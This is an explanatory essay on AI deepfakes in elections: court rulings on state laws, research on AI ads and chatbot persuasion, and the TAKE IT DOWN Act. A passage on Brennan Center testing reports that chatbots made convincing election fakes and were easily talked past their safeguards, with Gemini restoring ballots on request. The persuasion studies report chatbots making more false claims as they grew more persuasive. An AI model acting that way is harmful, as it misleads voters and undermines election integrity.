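In spring 2026 a committee called Accountability in State Government sent mailers attacking three Republicans running in primaries for the Montana legislature. Its treasurer, Dan Bartel, was a former Republican legislator. Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that two of the mailers used real photographs of Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, with pride flags and pronoun buttons added. The text accused them of spending taxpayers' money on a "woke agenda" because they had voted for an annual bill of arts and culture grants. Bartel had also voted for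 the bill, which passed the state House 95 to 5 in 2023. A third mailer showed Llew Jones in front of a gas pump with fuel priced at an "arm" and a "leg".

All three mailers drew complaints to the commissioner. Carlson pointed out that the law didn't stop Bartel from lying about her or altering her photograph, and only required him to disclose that he had. Democratic state senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored the law, made the same defense in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. Bartel's lawyers replied that the disclaimer would force him to label his own legal speech as false.

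Ellis is right that a disclaimer is a lighter burden than a ban. But Montana's disclaimer must do much more than tell readers that someone used AI. A committee mocking a politician's voting record would have to call its own picture deceptive, which spoils the joke and arguably concedes the argument. A neutral label would probably be easier to defend, though a court could still object to it as compelled speech.

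Bartel and the committee sued on May 6. On August 20, the day before the hearing, Commissioner Chris Gallus declared that the images "fall squarely" within definitions of satire and promised to dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. So the exemption for satire did cover the mailers, but the regulator took four months to say so after Carlson complained on April 20, and that delay makes the exemption of limited use to someone who wants to mail a flyer next week.

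Judge Susan Watters decided that the promised dismissals did not end the case. On September 16 she granted a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while a lawsuit continues. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law restricts speech based on its content and viewpoint, and therefore had to pass strict scrutiny.

Strict scrutiny requires the state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* explains that a law is not narrowly tailored if another effective approach would restrict less speech. Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but ruled against Montana on narrow tailoring.

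Monforton and Schulman had given her several reasons to rule that way. Montana's law punished negligence, while California's had required knowledge and Hawaii's recklessness. It carried criminal penalties as well as the civil ones found in California's law, and it did not require that harm be likely. They conceded that the state could still enforce its existing ban on voter interference and coercion, pass narrow laws against actual harm, teach voters digital literacy, and answer false speech with true speech.

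A state that legislates against diffuse harm will often struggle to show that its law is narrowly tailored. Some of Carlson's voters may have believed that she wore a pronoun button, but suppressing one mailer would have done almost nothing for trust in Montana's elections and would have directly limited criticism of her record. Montana could answer that the benefit comes from suppressing many fakes together, much as Feinberg argued about car exhaust. That answer reasonably addresses the size of the benefit, but it doesn't explain why a narrower law or a public rebuttal would have failed.

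The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited judges' power to block a government policy for people who have not sued. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that the order allowed the advertising Bartel had planned for the general election. Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else, and many campaigns without a lawyer will presumably add the disclaimer or drop the advertisement, even though a federal judge thinks the law is probably unconstitutional.

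### The California and Hawaii rulings

Montana's lawyers were defending a type of law that had already failed elsewhere. California had passed two such laws. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits over digitally created or modified election content that was "materially deceptive," and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such content when users reported it.

Christopher Kohls, a social media influencer, challenged AB 2839, California's election deepfake law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law on October 2, 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez agreed that California had a valid interest in protecting elections, but thought the usual remedy for false political speech was more speech. The satire site The Babylon Bee and others later joined the case.

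AB 2839 protected candidates' reputations and also punished content that could undermine confidence in elections, as Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction* reports. Mendez found the law's standards of harm subjective and hard to ascertain at best. The provision on confidence in elections came closest to naming the diffuse harm that worries legislators. It was also among the hardest to apply, because true reports of a badly run election undermine confidence too, and a judge would have to guess how much any one video added to the damage.

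Mendez permanently struck down the law on August 29, 2025. The California Attorney General (2025) had argued that it prevented fraud on voters and was narrow enough to be upheld. According to The Washington Times (2025), Mendez conceded that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity" but rejected censorship as the solution. Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he found the law was not the least restrictive way to protect elections. He also found that it censored speech and compelled it, since satirists had to label their deepfakes.

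The same judge had struck down AB 2655 earlier that month, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. According to The Washington Stand, an advocacy outlet, he based that ruling on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on the free-speech arguments. A state that wants platforms to remove political deepfakes therefore has to overcome Section 230 as well as the First Amendment.

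California appealed the AB 2839 ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In March 2026, two free-speech groups asked the court to uphold Mendez's decision (Cohn, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom*). Montana and Hawaii are in the same circuit, so its ruling would matter for all three states' laws.

The January 2026 Hawaii ruling concerned a ban on distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate. The court objected that the ban required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk, whereas defamation and fraud law normally require harm. New Mexico's disclaimer law may also be blocked. The Babylon Bee (2026) asked a federal court to block it in August, after posting a satirical New Mexico travel advertisement without the disclaimer.

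These judges rely heavily on counterspeech, which means answering false speech with true speech. It works badly against a fake that appears the night before a vote. It may also work badly against the loss of trust, since voters who believe nothing will not believe the correction either. This is probably the states' best argument, but it depends on evidence that voters are becoming that distrustful and that deepfakes are the reason. A state would also have to show that its law would restore some of that trust.

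### Minnesota's law survives for now

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media within 90 days before an election with the intent to influence voters, according to AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. The law has survived two challenges so far, both for reasons largely unrelated to free speech.

Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked for an injunction against Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, turned her down on February 9, 2026, because she had waited 16 months after the law passed. The state could keep enforcing the law during the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reported that the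 court agreed Franson had standing, the legal right to bring the case.

X Corp., which runs the social network X, brought the other challenge, arguing that the law violated the Constitution and conflicted with Section 230. In 2025 the trial court paused the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit had ruled in the earlier case, but let the Section 230 claim go ahead (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025).

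That December, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the Section 230 claim, ruling that X had no standing to bring it because it had not shown that it was likely to break the law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X was "agnostic" about why its users shared deepfakes, while the law required an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The intent requirement therefore helped Minnesota both by narrowing the law and by keeping a wealthy opponent from challenging part of it. Users who post deepfakes can still face charges.

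Neither decision settled whether the law is constitutional. In July 2026, Monforton and Schulman counted only two courts, in California and Hawaii, that had ruled on whether political deepfake laws violate the First Amendment. According to MPR News (2026), Minnesota's separate law against AI tools that make nude images of real people may be easier to defend than California's law, which restricted protected political speech.

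Federal judges have ruled against the laws of three states out of 31, all in trial courts. The plaintiffs included professional satirists and a committee whose mailers the regulator himself called satire, about the most sympathetic challengers such a case could have. A state would have a stronger case if it were prosecuting someone for releasing a convincing fake confession on the eve of a vote. But it would be defending the same statute, and a court would first ask how much other speech the statute covers.

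### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to stay home and save their vote for November. The political consultant Steven Kramer was responsible for the calls. Powers Gardner and Cleland use the case to argue that prosecutors don't need a special AI law to pursue election deception.

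This was a targeted attack on an election. Investigators could identify the culprit, the recipients and the vote he wanted to influence. The false message was obviously meant to keep people from voting in the primary, so it was clearly wrong even without a theory of how synthetic media affects democracy.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million under existing rules against faking caller ID. Those rules cover the number shown on the recipient's phone, so they would have applied equally if a human impressionist had voiced the call. State prosecutors charged him under existing laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

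A jury acquitted him of every state charge in June 2025. His defence had argued that the laws did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. It's hard to know which argument persuaded the jurors. The case only partly supports relying on old laws, because the federal rule on phone calls led to a large fine but the state laws written for elections led to no convictions. A law aimed at a targeted act is easier to justify than one aimed at public distrust, but it can still fail to cover the act if the legislature described it badly.

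### Punishing lies about voting

Powers Gardner and Cleland propose that states close such gaps by punishing specific kinds of deception, whatever the technology. The laws would cover anyone who misinforms voters about when, where or how to vote, poses as a candidate or election official, invents an endorsement, or hides who paid for a message. Prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and intended to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The laws would apply only shortly before a vote, when there is least time for a rebuttal, and mainly to campaigns, committees and paid consultants rather than everyone who shares a clip. They would protect satire and news reporting.

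They object to laws that single out AI partly for practical reasons. If a legislature defines AI narrowly, a deceiver can switch to another tool, and if it defines AI broadly, the law may cover ordinary photo editing. A ban on telling voters the wrong election date has neither problem. It also has a better chance in court because the harm is concrete, since someone who believes the lie may miss the chance to vote. Powers Gardner and Cleland note that the court that struck down AB 2839 suggested that a narrow rule on false statements about the mechanics of voting could be constitutional.

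Their evidence that narrow laws survive is thinner. Texas has kept its 2019 deepfake law, but nobody has challenged it as forcefully as Kohls and others challenged California's. A Texas appeals court also struck down a broader provision of the same statute. Old laws against deceiving voters have failed in other ways. In 2025 a federal appeals court overturned a prominent conviction under a Reconstruction-era conspiracy statute because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy.

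The proposal's main weakness is that it does little about the wider loss of trust. It might cover the images Trump's campaign circulated in 2024 that falsely suggested Taylor Swift supported him, because they fabricated an endorsement. The campaign's picture of Kamala Harris at a communist rally would probably be legal, since it contained no false information about voting and no fabricated endorsement.

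Powers Gardner and Cleland begin their article with an even harder example. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June 2026 primary, people altered public footage of ballot counting with AI to support claims of fraud. They write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate advertisements than about fake evidence for whatever conspiracy theory is circulating on election night. Yet such a video may impersonate nobody and contain no lie about how to vote, and it may appear after the polls close, when Powers Gardner and Cleland's rules would no longer apply.

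AB 2839 at least tried to address this problem by applying for 60 days after an election and covering content that could undermine confidence in the result. A narrower version might punish only people who knowingly fabricate footage of a vote count. A specific lie about a specific event is easier to judge than a loss of confidence, but Mendez doubted in 2024 that even a law limited to known falsehoods that caused tangible harm would survive. Election officials would still have to rely mostly on publishing the original footage quickly and hoping that people believe it.

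## What is known about AI's effect on voters

Courts blocked deepfake laws partly because the states could not show how much harm a fake does. Researchers have tried to measure three possible effects on voters.

A fake image or video may persuade the people who see it. To test this, researchers show the fake to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's opinions with those of people who didn't see it. A chatbot may persuade people by arguing with them, so researchers record their opinions before and after a conversation. AI content may also make people trust everything less, including genuine news. This effect is the hardest to measure because it could happen slowly and to the whole electorate, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

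Evidence about one of AI's effects on voters may be of little use in judging the others. For example, a voter who isn't fooled by an obvious fake may still doubt the next genuine video.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the ads.

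The increase is steep partly because the 2024 figure was only about $50,000, according to a Wesleyan Media Project estimate reported in Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026). The project's researchers look for AI disclaimers, follow news reports and check ads for signs of AI. They had found 33 ads that used AI by May 2026 and 164 by September, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They consider this an undercount because AI use is not always detectable. But they also count ads that AI only enhanced, so the spending totals do not measure how much was spent on deceptive ads.

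Ads known to use AI also accounted for less than 2% of projected spending on political advertising for the midterms. AdImpact, the firm that supplies the project's spending estimates, projected in 2025 that the total would be about $10.8 billion.

One of the most realistic AI-generated ads came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, reciting some of Talarico's own most controversial statements. Walker (2026) explains in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the ad changed some of the wording and left out context. A viewer could get a false impression even though most of the words were real.

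Wesleyan Media Project researchers found no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads using AI that they had identified by September. The ads without disclaimers accounted for 78% of the spending. Many of them were probably legal under state laws, which vary.

### Did the ads change votes?

The Express Tribune (2026) reported in May that strategists and experts thought AI campaign ads were working. It cited a 2025 study in which people struggled to identify deepfake videos and changed their opinions after seeing them. The strategists' confidence is weak evidence because they sell their services to campaigns. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reported growing evidence that such ads may backfire on the candidates who use them.

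Voters say they dislike political deepfakes. In a poll of 1,568 likely voters that Shuham describes, about nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said, even with a disclosure. Talarico ran an ad attacking Paxton's use of AI, and another with the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI." But voters' dislike may not deter campaigns, which keep buying negative ads even though people tell pollsters they dislike those too.

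Republicans placed most of the AI ads and lost both houses of Congress, but this does not show that the ads backfired. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the ads may have won some votes in a year when Republicans lost many more for other reasons.

A post-election analysis can't easily establish what would have happened without AI ads, even if it shows who bought them, where they ran and how those races turned out. Campaigns choose where to advertise, and a candidate who is behind may be more willing to risk a deepfake. AI ads would then be more common in losing campaigns even if every ad gained votes. An analyst would also have to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the message, since Paxton could have attacked Talarico with the same quotations in plain text.

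A campaign could measure an AI ad's effect on voters by running it in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional ad with the same message in others, but it would have little reason to publish the result. The clearest published evidence on individual fakes therefore comes from surveys. In *Political Deepfakes are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans invented political scandals as video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed the scandal had happened, but the same story was about as convincing as a headline or an audio clip. The experiment shows that fakes can deceive people, but it gives little support to laws that treat AI video as uniquely deceptive. Video generators have improved since, so the comparison needs repeating.

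### The fakes of 2024

The 2024 elections give some idea of how campaigns and others used the earlier tools. The Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected from elections around the world, and found that half involved no intent to deceive (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is not an AI Problem*, 2024). Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from government retaliation.

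Kapoor and Narayanan thought that, in the deceptive cases, people could have made similar content cheaply without AI by hiring an impersonator or editing a photograph. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire only partly supports this view. PolitiFact reported that the magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. An impersonator could have recorded it, but would probably have charged more.

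Their study counts known cases but does not measure how many people believed them, so it can't show that deepfakes had no effect. It also covers a period when many campaigns avoided AI for fear of criticism. PolitiFact reported that this reluctance was fading by June 2026, partly because the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had made them seem normal.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Unlike a campaign ad, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how much difference this makes.

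For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after. The measured effect was the difference between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

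One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points. Other results suggest where such an effect comes from:

| What changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, same model | 2.9 to 3.6 points more |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points more |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points more |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 points more |

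The last result is at odds with the common fear that AI will win elections by tailoring its message to each voter's personality. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found a substantial one. Hackenburg's result is more convincing because the sample was far larger, although the two experiments also used different conversations and issues.

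AI can shift opinions even without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages changed attitudes to divisive policies, including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, a month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. An initial shift of ten points would therefore shrink to about four.

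The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates. Before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for conventional political ads. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. American voters may have been harder to move because they already had firm opinions of both candidates, especially Trump.

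AI has also become more persuasive than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested it against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. When told to use facts and evidence, the best version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

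Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false. A model that has to produce many supporting facts probably runs out of accurate ones and starts adding false ones.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. According to Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai warn that this can happen even when a chatbot is explicitly instructed to be truthful.

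A rule against knowingly false statements about voting would not cover most of the chatbot's errors, because they concern policies and candidates, and a campaign that deploys the chatbot may not know what it tells each voter. Only the voter sees the conversation, so an opponent cannot correct the errors.

### Why an experimental effect may not reach the polls

Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 on an opinion scale will usually still vote for the opponent, so a ten-point change does not mean that ten voters in a hundred switch sides.

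The participants also agreed to take part and knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Nature Asia cautions that the results may therefore not carry over to real politics. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and the people most willing to do so may already support the candidate. Voters would also have good reason to see a campaign's chatbot as biased, which could make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased.

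A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 million people vote in a state and 100,000 of them talk to one candidate's chatbot. Suppose also that by election day the conversations have switched 4% of those people's votes to that candidate, which is a generous assumption. The candidate gains 4,000 votes and the opponent loses 4,000, which changes the margin by 0.16 percentage points, enough to decide only an extremely close race. If half of all voters talked to the chatbot, the margin would change by four points. If both candidates had equally good chatbots, much of the effect would cancel out.

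Even if AI has only small effects on votes today, it could have large ones later. Campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company that secretly instructed such a chatbot to favour one party would already have an audience.

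### What chatbots tell voters about elections

Few Americans seem to rely on chatbots for election news so far. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. Political questions made up 5% to 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. Users asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for advice on how to vote.

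Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, audited the answers that chatbots and Google's AI summaries gave about who could vote and when, where and how to do it. Bode and Groome report that most of these tools were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. Answers were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

An error rate of 5% to 8% could affect many people. Eight percent of American adults is about 21 million. If each had asked one question about voting rules, between 1 million and 1.7 million would have received a wrong answer. The real number is probably much smaller because many of them asked about other things, and not every wrong answer would stop someone from voting. Still, a person who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot's error loses their vote, which is a serious harm to that person.

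Chatbots' wrong answers about voting rules are a widespread harm, but researchers can measure it because questions about those rules have correct answers. An auditor can ask the same questions before every election, publish the error rates and check whether the developer has fixed the errors. Auditing a chatbot's effect on trust would be much harder.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots with false election claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, drawn partly from the social media posts of election deniers. All six consistently refused to endorse the claims but made smaller mistakes, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. For example, Anthropic's Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election but wrongly added that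 officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool tested produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box. Most of the chatbots failed to recognise such fakes, even those they had generated themselves. A voter who uses a chatbot to check a suspicious picture may therefore become more confident that a fake is real.

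The safeguards were also easy to get around. When the researchers asked for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, Runway's video tool replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back at the researchers' request. When the researchers repeated their tests in October, Gemini no longer added a visible watermark, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes.

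The Brennan Center's tests show what people can make with these tools, but not how many people made such fakes, how many voters saw them or whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI's change suggests that a developer can reduce the supply of realistic fakes without a court having to judge anyone's speech.

### The liar's dividend

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that he worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake than about people being fooled by fakes. Researchers call the benefit of escaping blame this way the liar's dividend.

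Politicians have already tried to dismiss damaging evidence as AI-generated. In 2024 CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had written offensive comments on a pornography forum. Robinson blamed AI, but PolitiFact reported that an expert called his explanation "nearly impossible". He lost the election heavily, though he might have lost by more if he had said nothing.

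In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling reports of real scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some participants then saw a made-up response in which the politician made this false claim, while others saw an apology or no response.

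A politician's false denials of a scandal increased support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They worked on supporters of both parties but largely failed when participants had seen video of the scandal. They did not reduce general trust in the media.

The results for video are encouraging, but they may be out of date. People who believed video was hard to fake had good reason to reject a politician's denial. Now that anyone can generate realistic video, the same denial may sound more plausible. Repeating the experiments with the same videos would show whether video evidence has lost its advantage.

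The finding about media trust also does not rule out a wider loss of trust, because each participant saw only one or a few denials and a voter may hear dozens over several years.

### Do fakes reduce trust in genuine material?

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama to about 2,000 people in the UK. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than they fooled. People who felt uncertain also trusted news on social media less.

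Warnings can have a similar effect. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them tell fake political videos from real ones, but did make them more likely to disbelieve real videos. The Montana plaintiffs proposed protecting voters through education, but a campaign that only teaches suspicion could increase the harm it is meant to prevent.

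Some loss of trust may also be reasonable, since a voter who used to believe every video should now believe fewer of them. Distrust becomes harmful when people reject genuine material along with the fakes, or stop trying to tell them apart. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until somebody proves otherwise. Researchers cannot distinguish this kind of distrust from sensible caution by asking only whether people trust the media.

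### Why a small loss of trust is hard to detect

These experiments measure reactions over minutes or weeks. A slow national decline in trust would require repeated surveys, and a small decline would be difficult to see in them. To compare two years, a researcher needs about

n = 2·p(1−p)·(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each survey. Here p is the share who trust election information and d is the drop the researcher wants to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real drop while limiting false alarms to 5%.

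If half the public starts out trusting election information, detecting a drop of five percentage points takes about 1,600 people per survey, which is fairly normal for a national poll. Detecting a drop of one point takes about 39,000 people per survey. A typical poll could therefore easily miss a one-point drop, even though one percent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people.

Even a survey large enough to detect a drop in trust would not show that AI caused it. Americans' trust in politicians and institutions was already falling, and AI spread at the same time as many other changes in politics and the media. Researchers could pay some randomly chosen people to use a social media feed without AI content for several months, but those people would still hear about deepfakes from other people.

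A more practical test would show a new random sample of people the same mixture of genuine and fake clips every year. If people grew more suspicious of the fakes but still accepted the genuine clips, they would be adapting well. If they rejected more of both, trust in genuine evidence would be falling. The test would not identify the cause, but it would show whether the harm is growing. Because the test would not restrict anyone's speech, a government could fund it without first proving the harm in court.

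## Laws against nonconsensual intimate images

Nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person, real or AI-made, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, suits a targeted rule unusually well because a single victim can show the harm. A student whose classmates pass around a faked nude of her can identify herself in the picture, say that she never agreed to it and describe how it harmed her, and investigators can often find out who posted it. Detecting a small loss of trust, by contrast, might take a survey of tens of thousands of people.

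The speech these laws restrict also has little value. A faked nude of a classmate contributes nothing to public debate, whereas a crude deepfake of a politician may still be political criticism. A disclaimer would not help the classmate much, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. Most of those courts applied strict scrutiny, the test that election deepfake laws failed. The laws covered only images of identifiable people, required proof of knowledge or intent, and made exceptions for matters of public concern.

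Legislators wrote most of those laws with real photographs in mind. A defendant could argue that the courts' reasoning about privacy does not apply to fakes because a fake, unlike a real photograph, reveals nothing true about the person. This argument will probably fail for realistic fakes of private people because the injury is similar, but the six rulings don't settle it.

### What the federal offence covers

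In October 2023, classmates used AI tools to turn two high school girls' social media photos into explicit images. The girls' families called for a federal law, and in 2025 the U.S. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them.

To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

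- the defendant knowingly published it online;
- the person shown is identifiable and did not consent to publication;
- the image is realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine one;
- it does not show something the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially;
- it is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the image did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

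Makers of election fakes would seldom meet the last requirement, but in cases involving intimate images, the victim's testimony can satisfy it. If the victim is under 18, prosecutors instead have to show that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Separate laws cover child sexual abuse material.

| Offence | Maximum prison term, adult victim | Maximum prison term, victim under 18 |
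|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a fake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake | 18 months | 30 months |

Courts must also order offenders to compensate their victims. But the act punishes publication and threats, so someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it commits no offence under it. It may not even cover sending the image to one other person. Congress did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service points out that a court could read the word as making something generally known.

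James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the act. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio). Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that he used them to make more than 700 images for a website devoted to child sexual abuse material. He also harassed his victims with calls, texts and threats of violence.

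Strahler received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That is many times the maximum for a single offence under the act. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. Both were already crimes, so prosecutors would have had a serious case against him without the new law.

Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), citing an investigation by the newsletter Court Watch, reported that the Justice Department had won at least three cases involving manipulated images by July 2026. Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the act would work as well against an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes one picture of one person. Those cases are much more common, and a federal prosecutor has little reason to spend months on each.

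In June 2026, the Justice Department also seized website domains that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### How removal works

The criminal offence took effect as soon as the president signed the act on 19 May 2025. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process, which works as follows:

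1. The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a written request. It must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that they believe in good faith that it is not consensual.
2. If the request is valid, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most.
3. Within the same 48 hours, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any known identical copies.
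4. If the platform does nothing, the victim can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

The removal duty covers social media, messaging apps and most other services built on user posts, as well as sites that publish nonconsensual images as a business. Email and internet providers are exempt. Unlike the criminal offence, the duty does not depend on the poster's intent or on proof of harm, so removal is much faster than prosecution.

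The act is somewhat unclear about whether platforms must remove fakes. Its criminal part distinguishes "digital forgeries" from "intimate visual depictions", while its removal part mentions only the latter, so a platform could argue that it need not remove fakes. This reading is strained, since the act defines a forgery as a type of intimate depiction. The FTC (2026) also announced when enforcement began that the duty covers images "real or fake".

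The duty to remove copies is also vague, because the act does not define "reasonable efforts". The website Tech Jack Solutions expects the FTC's first enforcement action to show how the agency interprets the phrase. The duty covers only "identical" copies, which a platform can recognise by their hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file. Anyone with an AI tool can make a slightly different picture of the same person in seconds, and the victim must then find it and send another request.

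The FTC first sent letters in May 2026 reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. The FTC announced that it then warned 12 websites offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal process. These warnings were not formal findings of a violation, according to the FTC's letter template. In a September notice (FTC, 2026), the agency was still explaining to victims how to report a platform that doesn't take down intimate images.

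The letters to the nudify sites show the limits of using a removal law against sites that make the images. The FTC complained that the sites gave victims no way to request removal. A site could add a request form and still make fake nudes for customers who download them and post them elsewhere.

### False requests and over-removal

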